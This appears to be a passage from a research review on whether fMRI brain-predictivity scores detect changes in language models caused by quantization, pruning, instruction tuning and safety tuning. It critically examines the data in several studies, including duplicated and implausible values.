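Brain predictivity fell sharply in the smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, when half of its weights were removed. The model scored 0.830 before pruning, 0.847 with 10 percent of its weights removed, 0.824 with 25 percent removed and 0.608 with half removed. The last score is 27 percent lower than the original, and its confidence interval (0.504 to 0.712) lies well below the original's (0.781 to 0.879). Brain predictivity can therefore detect severe damage.

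The study gives no benchmark scores for the pruned models, so it cannot show whether brain predictivity detects damage that benchmarks miss. Removing half the weights of a small model without retraining would probably harm its answers as well. Oota and colleagues mention that a measure called SER worsened in Qwen2.5-3B at 50 percent pruning, although the model's brain score changed little. They interpret this as a decline in linguistic competence, but they do not define SER or give its values.

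### Probes in place of benchmarks

Oota and colleagues report that compression harmed some linguistic skills but left brain scores largely unchanged, which they call a "dissociation between task performance and brain predictivity". They measured those skills with FlashHolmes, which uses linear probes, so the result does not compare brain scores with behavioural benchmarks.

FlashHolmes is a shorter version of Holmes, a collection of tests of linguistic knowledge that Waldis and colleagues published in 2024. It has nearly 200 datasets covering 66 linguistic phenomena in five categories: morphology (word forms), syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning. The tests apply a probe to the language model's activations instead of asking the model questions. In one task, the probe predicts whether a sentence's object is singular or plural.

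The study therefore compares two ways of measuring activations. A low probe score shows that a simple classifier can no longer easily extract some information, but the model might still use that information when it writes. To find out whether brain predictivity detects changes that benchmarks miss, researchers would need to run benchmarks such as MMLU on the same compressed models. Oota and colleagues report no such results.

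The scores that Oota and colleagues published for a selection of 14 tasks also give limited support for their claim that compression degrades skills. In the 3B LLaMA model, AWQ and SmoothQuant lowered no score by more than 0.006. In Qwen2.5-3B, the score for an object's grammatical gender fell from 0.482 to 0.402, but they lowered no other score by more than 0.004. None of the listed morphology scores fell by more than 0.008 in any quantized model, although Oota and colleagues name morphology as one of the areas that compression degrades. The full benchmark might show larger losses.

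The clearest losses were in discourse under GPTQ. In both 3B models, scores on two tests of bridging fell from about 0.80 to between 0.41 and 0.43. Bridging is the inference that links "the door" to "the house" in "We reached the house. The door was open."

The 1B LLaMA model shows the opposite pattern. Its GPTQ version had the largest drop in brain score of any quantized model, but none of its 14 listed probe scores fell by more than 0.001. A lower brain score need not mean that a model has lost an ability. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models tuned to predict brain recordings poorly, with no significant loss in language modelling.

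A steady brain score is just as hard to interpret. The activations may have changed very little, or they may have changed in ways that a newly fitted regression can compensate for. Measuring the similarity between the original and compressed models' activations would help distinguish these possibilities, but Oota and colleagues did not measure it.

### Unexplained values

Several values in the February 2026 preprint need clarification, and some of them bear on its main conclusions.

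Qwen2.5-3B and the 3B LLaMA model both score lower on discourse tests under GPTQ, and their GPTQ scores are identical. Each scored 0.433 and 0.410 on the two bridging tests and 0.410 on a test of coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Two models from different companies are unlikely to match to three decimal places on all three tests by chance.

Seven other probe scores, including all three listed syntax scores, are identical for the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B and the SmoothQuant version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. If these values were copied by mistake, most of the evidence that GPTQ harmed discourse and syntax in Qwen2.5-3B would disappear.

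In the t-tests for the 8B LLaMA model, several t-values are infinite and others are in the hundreds of trillions. This happens when the standard error is zero, or zero apart from a computer's rounding error. Here, that would mean AWQ raised every participant's score by exactly 0.010 and GPTQ lowered every score by exactly 0.020. Noisy brain recordings should not produce such uniform differences. Without an explanation, these tests can't count as evidence about the effect of either method.

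The original Qwen2.5-1.5B model also has two scores, 0.850 in one table and 0.830 in another. This gap of 0.020 is larger than GPTQ's effect on Qwen2.5-3B. The differences between the original and its AWQ and GPTQ versions are the same in both analyses, so whatever caused the gap probably shifted all three scores equally. But scores from separate analyses are still not safe to compare, even for the same model.

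In the slides for their ICML talk, Oota and colleagues again report nine participants, single out GPTQ and describe the heavily pruned 1.5B model as collapsing. The slides contain no score tables, so they do not resolve these points. The significant GPTQ losses in Qwen2.5-7B and the two smaller LLaMA models do not depend on the duplicated probe scores or the infinite t-values, and remain the best evidence that quantization can lower brain predictivity.

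There appears to be no second study of quantized or pruned language models to check these results against. The nearest evidence concerns distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) includes a distilled version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and finds that it still predicts activity in the brain's language regions. But this result doesn't show how much predictivity the model lost through distillation. The DeepSeek models that Oota and colleagues used were also distilled, but their study did not test the effect of distillation.

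### The effect of model size

In Oota and colleagues' data on uncompressed models, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.073 higher on brain predictivity than Qwen2.5-1.5B, a difference about five times as large as GPTQ's effect on the 3B model. The 14B model scored the same as the 3B model, and the researchers conclude that brain predictivity plateaus at about 3B parameters.

Earlier work found that brain predictivity keeps rising well beyond that size. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used public recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. They compared models from Meta's OPT family with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity rose by roughly 4.4 percent for each tenfold increase in model size and levelled off above about 30 billion parameters. *fMRI predictors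 based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) found a similar rise across 28 models. The trend was clearest within a model family, since newer families such as Mistral and Qwen outperformed the older OPT.

The two results may not conflict. Going from 3B to 14B is 0.67 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the slope of 4.4 percent per tenfold increase predicts a gain of 2.9 percent, or 0.027 on a score of 0.924. Antonello and colleagues also report an overall gain of about 15 percent from 125M to 30B, which predicts a larger gain of 0.039 if it is spread evenly over the same scale. The t-value for the comparison between Qwen2.5-3B and the 14B model implies that Oota and colleagues could detect a difference of about 0.03, so their study was barely sensitive enough for the expected rise. *IIIT-H Study Challenges 'Bigger Is Better' AI Theory for Brain Research*, an article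 in the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle, presented the work as an attempt to disprove Antonello's findings, but Oota and colleagues write that their results do not overturn the scaling laws.

Their scores also do not form a smooth plateau. In the DeepSeek family, the 3B model scored 0.08 higher than the 7B model. This difference is significant and as large as the gap between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, so something other than size must affect the scores.

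The same doubt applies to their attempt to reconstruct the stories from brain recordings, which used three uncompressed LLaMA models. One measure, BLEU-1, counts how many of the generated words also occur in the real text. In the table, the 3B model scored 0.120, the 1B model 0.111 and the 8B model 0.070, so the 1B model came close to the 3B model and clearly beat the 8B model. In the discussion, however, they attribute the 0.070 to the 1B model and conclude that 1B models do much worse.

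Too few recordings could make scores plateau at a smaller model size. Larger models have more activations per layer, so the regression must learn more weights from the same number of scans. With four delayed copies of each activation, the regression has 28,672 inputs for OPT-30B and 36,864 for OPT-66B. Antonello and colleagues had about 33,000 scans per person and suspect that scores stopped rising above 30B because this was too few. Oota and colleagues had only about a ninth as many. But a lack of data doesn't remove the advantage of size entirely, because OPT-30B still beat OPT-125M when Antonello and colleagues fitted the regression on a single story.

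Other studies found no advantage for larger models, or even a disadvantage. *When smaller language models align better with the brain* (Yu and Li, 2025) compared four versions of ALBERT, a family of small language models, using recordings of 52 people reading. The smallest version, with 12 million parameters, reached an average correlation of 0.085 across the cortex, and the largest, with 235 million, reached 0.082, a small but significant difference.

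The trend can also reverse for predictions based on a model's outputs, such as surprisal, which measures how improbable each word is under the model. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2026) tested 17 models on two sets of recordings and found that surprisal from the larger models predicted the recordings less well, so better next-word prediction does not guarantee a closer match to the brain.

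Larger models usually score higher, which may be partly because they give the regression more activations to use as inputs. *From Language to Cognition* compared eight Pythia models, all trained on the same text, using the same number of language-responsive activations from each. With that number fixed, the average score declined from 1B to 6.9B parameters. The ranking of the models was largely the same whether 128, 1,024 or 4,096 activations were used. This problem does not affect comparisons between a quantized or pruned model and its original, because rounding weights or setting them to zero does not change the number of activations per layer.

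## Does instruction or safety tuning change brain predictivity?

Most comparisons of instruction-tuned models with their originals found slightly higher brain predictivity after tuning, though one large study found no change. No study appears to have been designed to measure the effect of safety tuning, but one included a safety-tuned model, whose brain predictivity barely changed.

### Studies that found a rise

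Aw and colleagues compared five T5 models from Google and three LLaMA models from Meta with 17 instruction-tuned versions of them. Instruction tuning raised the score of each model's best layer, averaged over three sets of fMRI recordings, by an average of 6.2 percent. The gain was 6.9 percent for people reading short passages, 8.0 percent for people listening to stories and 3.8 percent for people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Some of the larger models gained little or nothing, possibly because they were already close to the noise ceiling.

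The instructions explain only part of the gain. Aw and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and trained a second copy on the same data with the instructions deleted. Brain predictivity rose in both models, but less in the second. Some of the gain therefore came from further training on this kind of text, even without the instructions.

In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) used RSA instead of regression to compare nine original models and 14 tuned versions with brain recordings from five people reading single words and sentences. At the last layer, 13 of the 14 tuned versions scored higher than their originals, and the average gain across all 14 was about 7 percent. The exception was a tuned version of Mistral-7B, which scored 0.248, compared with 0.253 for the original. At the middle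 layer, the same version scored higher than the original (0.256 compared with 0.233), so the direction of the effect can depend on the layer.

*Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. The study tested 14 models on brain recordings of Mandarin speakers listening to *The Little Prince*, but only five of the models had both an original and a tuned version. The paper concludes that tuning significantly raised the correlation with brain activity, but its results section reports only a trend towards significance.

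With only five pairs, a permutation test can flip the signs of the differences in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.03125. The gain on a translation-matching task has exactly this p-value, so the tuned model scored higher in all five pairs. If Lei and colleagues used the same test for the brain correlations, at least one tuned model scored no higher than its original.

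*Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) found a larger difference in models that process video as well as text. Instruction-tuned video models were about 15 percent better than multimodal models without such tuning at predicting brain recordings from people watching films. The tuned models received task instructions along with the film, so the prompts may account for some of the difference.

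Tuning may also change which layers predict the brain best. *Studying the link between human preference alignment and neural alignment in LLMs* (Masias et al., 2026), a preliminary conference abstract, reports that post-training moves the peak towards the middle-to-late layers, but gives no numbers. If the effect is real, reporting only the best layer's score could hide it, because the peak can move to another layer while the score stays the same.

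### A study that found no effect

*Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models matched human readers better, but instruction tuning made no difference. The study used brain scans and eye movements recorded together while 50 people read five science articles.

Gao and colleagues used regressions to predict brain activity and how often readers' eyes jumped back from one word to an earlier one. Their predictors were the model's attention weights rather than its activations. An attention weight is how much information a word takes from an earlier word at a given layer. LLaMA 7B has 32 attention heads in each layer, and each head computes its own weight for every such pair of words.

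The table combines two results from the supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*. Alpaca and Vicuna are instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA. Next-word loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the actual next word, so lower is better.

| Model | Next-word loss on the articles | fMRI score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.876 | 0.500 |
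| Alpaca 7B | 5.378 | 0.501 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.256 | 0.492 |
| LLaMA 13B | 4.873 | 0.583 |
| Alpaca 13B | 5.399 | 0.579 |
| Vicuna 13B | 5.781 | 0.576 |

Tuning made every model worse at predicting the next words of the articles people read in the scanner, yet the fMRI scores hardly changed. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the rise from 4.876 to 5.378 means that Alpaca 7B typically gave the real next word about 40 percent less probability than LLaMA 7B did. The higher loss does not necessarily mean that tuning damaged the models, since developers train them to answer requests and not to continue science articles. But it does show a clear change in the models' outputs, which this simple behavioural measure detected and the fMRI scores did not.

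The original LLaMA 13B predicted the next word no better than the original LLaMA 7B, but its fMRI score was 0.083 higher. Part of that difference may come from the regression, because the 13B model has more attention heads per layer (40) and so gives the regression more inputs. Tuning does not change the number of heads, so comparisons between a tuned model and its original avoid this problem.

Gao and colleagues also tested Meta's newer LLaMA3 models on recordings of 26 people listening to a Chinese audiobook. The supplement's text reports no difference between original and tuned models of the same size, but its tables contradict this. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.199 before tuning and 0.174 after, a 13 percent drop that is marked as highly significant. The standard deviations across participants are surprisingly small, at 0.002 to 0.003, compared with about 0.07 for the LLaMA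 models in the reading data. Until someone explains these values, they don't support either a null result or a real decline.

### Why the results differ

The choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement, because Ren et al. and Gao et al. both compared LLaMA with Vicuna. Vicuna scored higher than LLaMA in the RSA study, by 5 percent at 7B and 9 percent at 13B, but slightly lower at both sizes in the attention study. The Vicuna versions may not have been identical, but they were made from the same LLaMA models and the same kind of conversational data.

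A more likely cause is that Gao and colleagues used attention weights rather than activations. Attention weights show which words a layer draws on, while activations also carry what the layer has computed about those words. Tuning could change what a layer computes while barely changing which words it draws on. Gao and colleagues found that most tuned models had attention patterns close to their originals', so the regression received almost the same inputs before and after tuning. The exception was Vicuna 13B, whose attention clearly differed in the higher layers, but its fMRI score still barely changed.

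In the reviews published with the paper, one referee asked why attention weights should predict brain activity at all. Another, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, asked the researchers to compare how well ordinary activations from tuned and untuned models predict the recordings. The published analysis still uses attention weights.

Although RSA and regression respond differently to rescaled activations, the type of score probably isn't the main reason the results differ. In preliminary tests on newer models, Aw and colleagues found similar trends with regression, RSA and CKA. Their T5 results may owe more to the amount of tuning. Some of the T5 models were trained on FLAN, which has 15 million examples covering 1,836 tasks, while Alpaca has 52,000 examples.

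The studies also used different texts, from isolated words to whole stories. None of them made the decisive comparison, which would be to run the regression on the same models and recordings, once with attention weights and once with activations.

### One safety-tuned model

Most tuned models in these studies, including Alpaca and Vicuna, were instruction-tuned to be helpful assistants, which is different from safety tuning. Others, such as Meta's LLaMA2-chat, had both kinds of training, so their scores can't show what safety tuning contributed.

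The Amber models in Ren and colleagues' study allow a cleaner comparison. Amber is the original 7B model, and AmberChat is its instruction-tuned version. LLM360's *AmberSafe* model card describes a third version, made by training AmberChat to prefer the safe answer in pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The table also gives the card's scores on MT-Bench, a behavioural benchmark that rates conversational ability out of ten.

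| Model | Brain similarity, last layer | Brain similarity, middle layer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | 0.204 | 0.212 | 2.49 |
| AmberChat | 0.226 | 0.243 | 5.43 |
| AmberSafe | 0.230 | 0.249 | 4.73 |

Last-layer similarity rose by 0.0225 after instruction tuning and by another 0.0039, about a sixth as much, after safety tuning. The standard deviation of each score is about 0.015, and Ren and colleagues report no paired test of the difference between AmberChat and AmberSafe. Safety tuning may therefore have had no effect, or caused a small rise or a small fall.

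The MT-Bench score changed more clearly, dropping by 0.70 points. In this one case, an ordinary benchmark detected a loss in performance from safety tuning, while brain similarity rose slightly. The comparison doesn't include refusals, so we can't tell from it whether brain similarity tracks the property that safety tuning was meant to add. Ren and colleagues treat AmberSafe simply as a model tuned to human preferences and draw no conclusion about safety.

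### What recordings of stories leave out

Safety tuning could leave brain scores unchanged because a model's activations may hardly vary along its refusal direction while it reads ordinary stories. Suppose the two activations in the two-number toy model, a and b, are unrelated, b controls refusal, and a voxel responds equally strongly to one unit of each. During ordinary stories, a has a standard deviation of 1 and b only 0.1. Then b accounts for 0.1² / (1² + 0.1²), or about 1 percent, of the variance that the model can explain. Removing b would lower the voxel's correlation by about 0.5 percent, whereas the smallest significant loss for Qwen2.5-3B in Oota and colleagues' compression study was about 1.6 percent.

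Now suppose that a tenth of the texts are harmful requests, for which b is 4 instead of 0.5. The standard deviation of b rises to 3.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 1.05, and removing b would lower the correlation by about 31 percent, making the same damage obvious. This assumes that the voxel responds to whatever b represents. If no part of the brain does, adding harmful requests would not reveal the damage.

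Instruction tuning offers some indirect support for this argument. Gao and colleagues put instructions such as "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before the sentences from the articles. They report that the instructions changed the attention patterns of tuned models significantly more than random words did, and that the original models showed no such sensitivity. On plain text, tuned and original models had mostly similar attention patterns. Some effects of tuning therefore appeared only when the text contained an instruction. The evidence is not conclusive, because the tests in the supplement show only that each model's attention differed from its own attention to plain text, and they found this difference in the original models too.

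Recordings of conversation come closer to the way people use chat models. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) used recordings of seven people talking with a partner outside the scanner about everyday topics, such as family and moments of happiness. However, the study tested only models already tuned for conversation, so it can't show what the tuning changed.

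### Recordings of moral judgments

Some brain recordings do come from people reading about harm. In a 2013 study by Koster-Hale and colleagues, people in a scanner read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated how wrong each one was. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used these recordings in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* to score models before and after further training. They trained some models to predict the recordings, some to answer questions from the ETHICS benchmark about whether actions are wrong, and some to do both.

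Training on the ETHICS dataset, alone or together with brain recordings, did not significantly raise brain predictivity. For DeBERTa, the largest model tested, the average score was 0.271 before this training, 0.266 after training on ETHICS alone and 0.273 after training on both. RoBERTa's average fell from 0.173 to 0.145 after training on ETHICS alone, but its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1. Adding the recordings did not consistently improve accuracy on ETHICS either.

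This is the closest test of tuning in which both the tuning and the texts used in the brain recordings concern right and wrong, and it found no clear change. The result is limited evidence because the models had fewer than a billion parameters and gave moral verdicts instead of answering requests. They also predicted activity in regions linked to morality no better than activity in visual areas, which served as a control, so the scores may have reflected something other than the moral content of the scenarios.

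Better recordings of this type could still miss a loss of refusal. A story about a poisoning describes harm, but a user who requests a poison recipe wants the model to take part in it. If models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, as work by Zhao and colleagues suggests, moral scenarios might vary the harmfulness direction and leave the refusal direction almost constant. The participants also judged other people's actions and had no request to refuse. Suitable recordings would need people to read harmful and harmless requests matched in topic and length, and ideally to decide whether to help.

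Averaging over the whole brain could dilute an effect confined to a few regions. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) examines six brain systems separately and, for each, ranks six specialised versions of a model by how much better they predict voxels inside the system than outside it. Researchers could compare a safety-tuned model with its original in the same way, but they would still need recordings with the right content.

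### Are brain-like models safer?

Even if safety tuning did change a brain score, researchers would still have to show that a higher score means a safer model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) argues for learning from the brain in general, because humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they cope with unfamiliar situations, infer what others mean and cooperate. One proposal it examines is to fine-tune AI systems on brain recordings so that the systems represent the world more as people do.

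They also argue that systems built more like animals would make more predictable mistakes. Their example of a less predictable mistake is an image-recognition system that labels a cow on sand as a camel because it relies too much on the background. People can anticipate human errors better than errors of this kind, so human errors are easier to guard against.

Mineault and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that copying the brain wholesale would also copy human flaws: people wage war, favour their own groups and are easily manipulated. They recommend reproducing only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation. Brain predictivity doesn't distinguish these properties from the flaws. A model may represent cruelty much as people do, and so predict their brain activity well, without being any less willing to help someone be cruel.

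Direct tests are still scarce. The most encouraging earlier result comes from vision. As Karpov and colleagues note, Dapello and colleagues (2022) trained image models on brain recordings from macaques and made them more resistant to adversarial images, which are altered to cause mistakes. Karpov and colleagues could not test whether brain-like language models behave better, because their training failed to make the models more brain-like.

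Masias and colleagues fine-tuned language models to match brain recordings and found small but consistent gains on benchmarks of human preference, with no loss in task performance. People may prefer an answer because it is helpful or well written, so these gains don't necessarily mean the models behave more safely. The gains could also have come from the extra training rather than the brain data. A control model trained on mismatched recordings would show which, but the abstract doesn't mention one.

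## Does a lower brain score mean a model has lost an ability?

A lower brain score can mean that a model has lost an ability. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Merlin and Toneva trained language models to predict brain recordings badly. Linear probes could then read less linguistic information from the models' activations. But brain scores can also fall while a model's grammar stays intact, and they change little as a model gains knowledge and reasoning ability late in training.

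### Training models to predict the brain badly

Models that differ in brain predictivity usually also differ in size, training text and much else, so comparing them can't show what a lower score means. Merlin and Toneva instead deliberately lowered the brain predictivity of GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They used brain recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from The Moth Radio Hour.

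Each model had two heads, which are small layers that turn activations into predictions. One head predicted words in the story, and the other predicted the brain recordings from the activations of the last layer. The training combined their losses:

L = 0.1 × L_words + 10 × L_brain

L_words is the usual loss for predicting words. L_brain is minus the squared correlation between predicted and real recordings, averaged over voxels, so better predictions lower it.

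A technique called gradient reversal then trained the brain head and the language model toward opposite goals. Ordinary training calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient reversal still updates the brain head this way, but it flips the gradient's sign before it reaches the language model, so the language model's weights shift to make the brain predictions worse.

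Suppose the brain head multiplies an activation of 2 by a weight of 0.5 and predicts 1, while the real recording is 3. Ordinary training would raise both the weight and the activation, but gradient reversal raises the weight and lowers the activation. To keep the predictions poor, the training has to make the information itself hard to extract. Simply shrinking an activation would not spoil the predictions for long, because the head keeps adjusting its weights to compensate. Flipping its sign would not help either, because a correlation of −0.3 has the same square as one of 0.3.

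The control models went through the same training, but with the scans shuffled so that each passage was paired with the wrong scan. Almost nothing in a text predicts a mismatched scan, so gradient reversal had little to remove.

Merlin and Toneva trained separate models for each participant and each of four held-out sections of text. They compared a misaligned model with its control only if the misaligned model predicted the brain significantly worse and the two did not differ significantly at predicting words. With BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models for six of the eight participants met both conditions.

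### What the misaligned models lost

The outcome measure was FlashHolmes, the collection of probes that Oota and colleagues used on compressed models. Merlin and Toneva ran each probe with six random seeds and counted a win when one model scored significantly higher than the other. A model that won in two of the four held-out sections had a win rate of 0.5 on that dataset.

Averaged over all combinations of model and recordings, the controls won significantly more often. The paper plots the win rates without listing them, but it does report the tests for each combination:

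| Model and recordings | Participants whose brain scores fell significantly | Did the controls win more often? | Areas with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | 7 | Yes (p < 0.001) | All five |
| BERT, Moth | 6 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | 7 | Not significantly (p = 0.055) | None |
| GPT-2, Moth | 3 | No consistent difference | None |
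| Llama, *Harry Potter* | 7 | Yes (p < 0.001) | Syntax, semantics |
| Llama, Moth | 8 | Yes (p < 0.001) | Syntax, morphology |

Losses were most common in syntax and semantics. The averaged results show a loss in all five areas, but it is not significant in any single area. One entry lists eight participants for Llama on the Moth stories, although the paper describes only six in that dataset.

The two GPT-2 results are weak for different reasons. On the Moth stories, the training lowered brain scores for only three participants, so there was little effect to test. On *Harry Potter*, it lowered them for seven, but the difference in probe scores was just short of significant.

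Win rates also don't measure how large the losses are. A win means that the gap between two models exceeded the variation between probe seeds, so even a tiny gap counts as a win if the seeds give nearly identical scores.

### What the shuffled scans rule out

Both sets of models trained on the same stories, with the same two heads and the same gradient reversal. They differed only in whether the scans matched the text, so that must explain their different results.

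The shuffled scans do not rule out a broader loss of linguistic information. A reader's brain responds to the words, grammar and meaning of a sentence, so activations that carry this information help to predict the recordings. Training that makes the predictions worse will tend to remove this information and so lower the probe scores. The same information does not help to predict shuffled scans, so training with them can leave it intact. The experiment supports the claim that brain predictivity and the probes depend on some of the same information more clearly than it supports Merlin and Toneva's stronger conclusion that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence.

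Removing one kind of information from a model can also damage other information correlated with it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) give the example of researchers who want to remove information about gender from a model that predicts people's professions. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, a classifier trained to detect gender will partly rely on features that indicate profession. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the gender features alone would be enough to detect gender perfectly. Removing everything the classifier uses then also makes the model worse at predicting professions.

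Their proof also covers adversarial training, which includes gradient reversal, but only under simplifying assumptions such as a frozen encoder. In their experiments, adversarial training failed mainly because it left some of the unwanted information behind. The severe collateral damage came from another method, which deletes whole directions from the activations. Their work is a reason to be cautious about the misaligned models, but it does not show that those models were damaged in the same way.

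A stricter control would remove something predictable from the text but absent from the brain recordings, such as a random number assigned to each word. If the probe scores fell just as far, the losses would be a side effect of removing information of any kind about the text.

Merlin and Toneva's method of matching models also has limits. A nonsignificant difference in word prediction does not prove that two models are equally good at it, and they tested word prediction only on held-out parts of the same stories. They also excluded pairs that failed the matching criterion, which removed any model whose brain score could fall only if its word prediction got worse. The results show what can happen when brain scores fall and word prediction does not, but not how often this occurs.

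For someone checking a changed model, the fact that brain predictivity and linguistic information fell together matters more than the reason. Word prediction, a measure based on outputs, stayed about level while both fell. An internal metric is supposed to catch this kind of hidden change, although here the researchers created the change by targeting the metric itself.

### From probes to behaviour

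Merlin and Toneva did not test whether the misaligned models gave worse answers. Lower probe scores make this plausible, but probes are poor predictors of behaviour, as *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found for grammar.

Researchers trained probes on 32 models to recover which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a behavioural benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

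None of the three types of syntax probe significantly predicted BLiMP scores. The best explained about 5 percent of the differences in score between models. Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the link that decides a BLiMP sentence pair, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The probe's result matched the model's result on the pair in only 40 to 60 percent of cases.

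These comparisons are between different models, so a drop in one model's own probe scores could still be a warning sign. Running BLiMP on the misaligned models and their controls would show whether the misaligned models had become worse at grammar.

### Training models to predict the brain better

If removing brain-relevant information harms a model, adding some might help it. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) calls fine-tuning a model on brain recordings "brain-tuning". Researchers also brain-tuned speech models in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), adding a layer that predicts fMRI recordings and training one model per participant to reduce the squared error of those predictions.

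Merlin and Toneva brain-tuned their three language models by leaving out gradient reversal, so both heads trained the model in the ordinary way. The tuned models beat the shuffled-scan controls in all six combinations (p < 0.001 for each). The average gains were significant in syntax and semantics.

However, the controls differed from the tuned models in two ways. Their scans were shuffled instead of correctly matched, and their training used gradient reversal. If reversal did some harm even with shuffled scans, the tuned models would have done better than the controls without learning anything from the brain data. The tuned models also did significantly better than the original models in four of the six combinations, which makes a real gain more likely, but the originals had no extra training on the stories. A control with shuffled scans and no reversal would separate the effect of the brain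 data from that of the extra training.

In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) used brain recordings from people doing deductive reasoning to fine-tune ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and to adjust the models' activations. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose by up to 13 percentage points. This suggests that brain recordings contain information that models can use, but not that an ordinary model with a lower brain score has lost an ability.

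### Grammar comes early in training and reasoning late

Researchers can test how brain predictivity relates to a model's abilities by tracking brain scores during the model's main training, when nobody manipulates them. *From Language to Cognition*, by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, did this with 34 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

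AlKhamissi and colleagues distinguished between two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal, or grammatical, competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the use of language to understand and act in the world, which also takes knowledge and reasoning. A reader needs only grammar to see the error in "The keys is on the table", but must know about keys to see what is wrong with "The keys are asleep on the table", which is grammatical. The researchers measured grammatical competence with BLiMP and a similar benchmark, SyntaxGym, and functional competence with six benchmarks of scientific, physical, social and everyday reasoning.

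Brain predictivity stayed close to that of an untrained model for the first 128 million training tokens, then rose sharply and peaked at around 8 billion. It stayed roughly flat from there until training ended at 300 billion. Grammar scores also levelled off early, while knowledge and reasoning scores kept improving. Across checkpoints, grammar scores predicted brain predictivity significantly better than knowledge and reasoning scores did.

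That doesn't prove that grammar drives the brain score, because anything a model learns early and then retains would follow a similar curve. Word meaning could drive the score instead. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) cites work by Kauf and colleagues, who found that changing the meaning of sentences lowered brain predictivity more than changing their word order.

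Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found a measure that follows grammar more closely than the ordinary brain score does. They compared how well a model predicts activity in the left half of the brain, which is dominant for language in most people, with how well it predicts activity in the right. In the open model OLMo-2 7B, an advantage for the left half emerged at about 10 billion training tokens, just as the model began to pass grammar tests and write well-formed text. The advantage did not follow the model's progress in arithmetic, world knowledge or reasoning. The pattern held in two Pythia models. It also held in French and Chinese, where both grammar and the left-right difference developed later because the model had trained mostly on English. The ordinary brain score starts to rise before grammar does, so the left-right difference may be a better sign of grammatical damage, but the study did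 not test it on compressed models.

### Checking abilities acquired late

In the Pythia models, about 97 percent of training came after brain predictivity had peaked. The models gained much of their knowledge and reasoning during that period, but their brain scores did not rise further. If compression removed those gains and left grammar intact, the score might not change. This is an inference, since compression does not run training backwards, but it makes a steady brain score weak evidence that a model has kept its knowledge or reasoning.

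The same concern applies to refusals, although most studies of instruction tuning, which also comes late, found a small rise in brain predictivity.

One reason for the early plateau is that AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond strongly to language but not to arithmetic. People with damage confined to these regions can lose much of their language and still reason and do mathematics. A score based on this network may therefore be a poor measure of a model's reasoning.

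Recordings from other brain regions could help. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect predictivity for the multiple demand network, which is involved in logical reasoning, to track functional competence more closely. But the texts in public datasets do not reliably engage that network, and most experiments that do engage it give one measurement per block of problems rather than per problem.

Xiao and colleagues found that language models explained a substantial share of the explainable variance in reasoning-related brain regions when all types of reasoning were pooled, but less within a single type. Part of the pooled score may therefore come from the models' ability to tell types of problem apart. A compressed model could keep that ability while getting worse at solving the problems.

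A model's brain score can also fall while its grammar scores hold steady. AlKhamissi and colleagues followed SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, over a much longer training run. Between 2 and 3 trillion tokens, its average brain score fell from 0.53 to 0.47, or 11 percent, while its BLiMP and SyntaxGym scores both stayed at 0.81. By 4 trillion tokens, the brain score had risen to 0.54. Nearly all of the drop came from one small dataset, in which five people read 52 sentences. The 11 percent drop is larger than any GPTQ caused in the models Oota and colleagues tested.

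### Why compression may leave the score flat

Merlin and Toneva used training to find and remove the information that predicts brain recordings. Compression does not target that information, so its errors can affect any part of the activations, including information that the recordings do not reflect.

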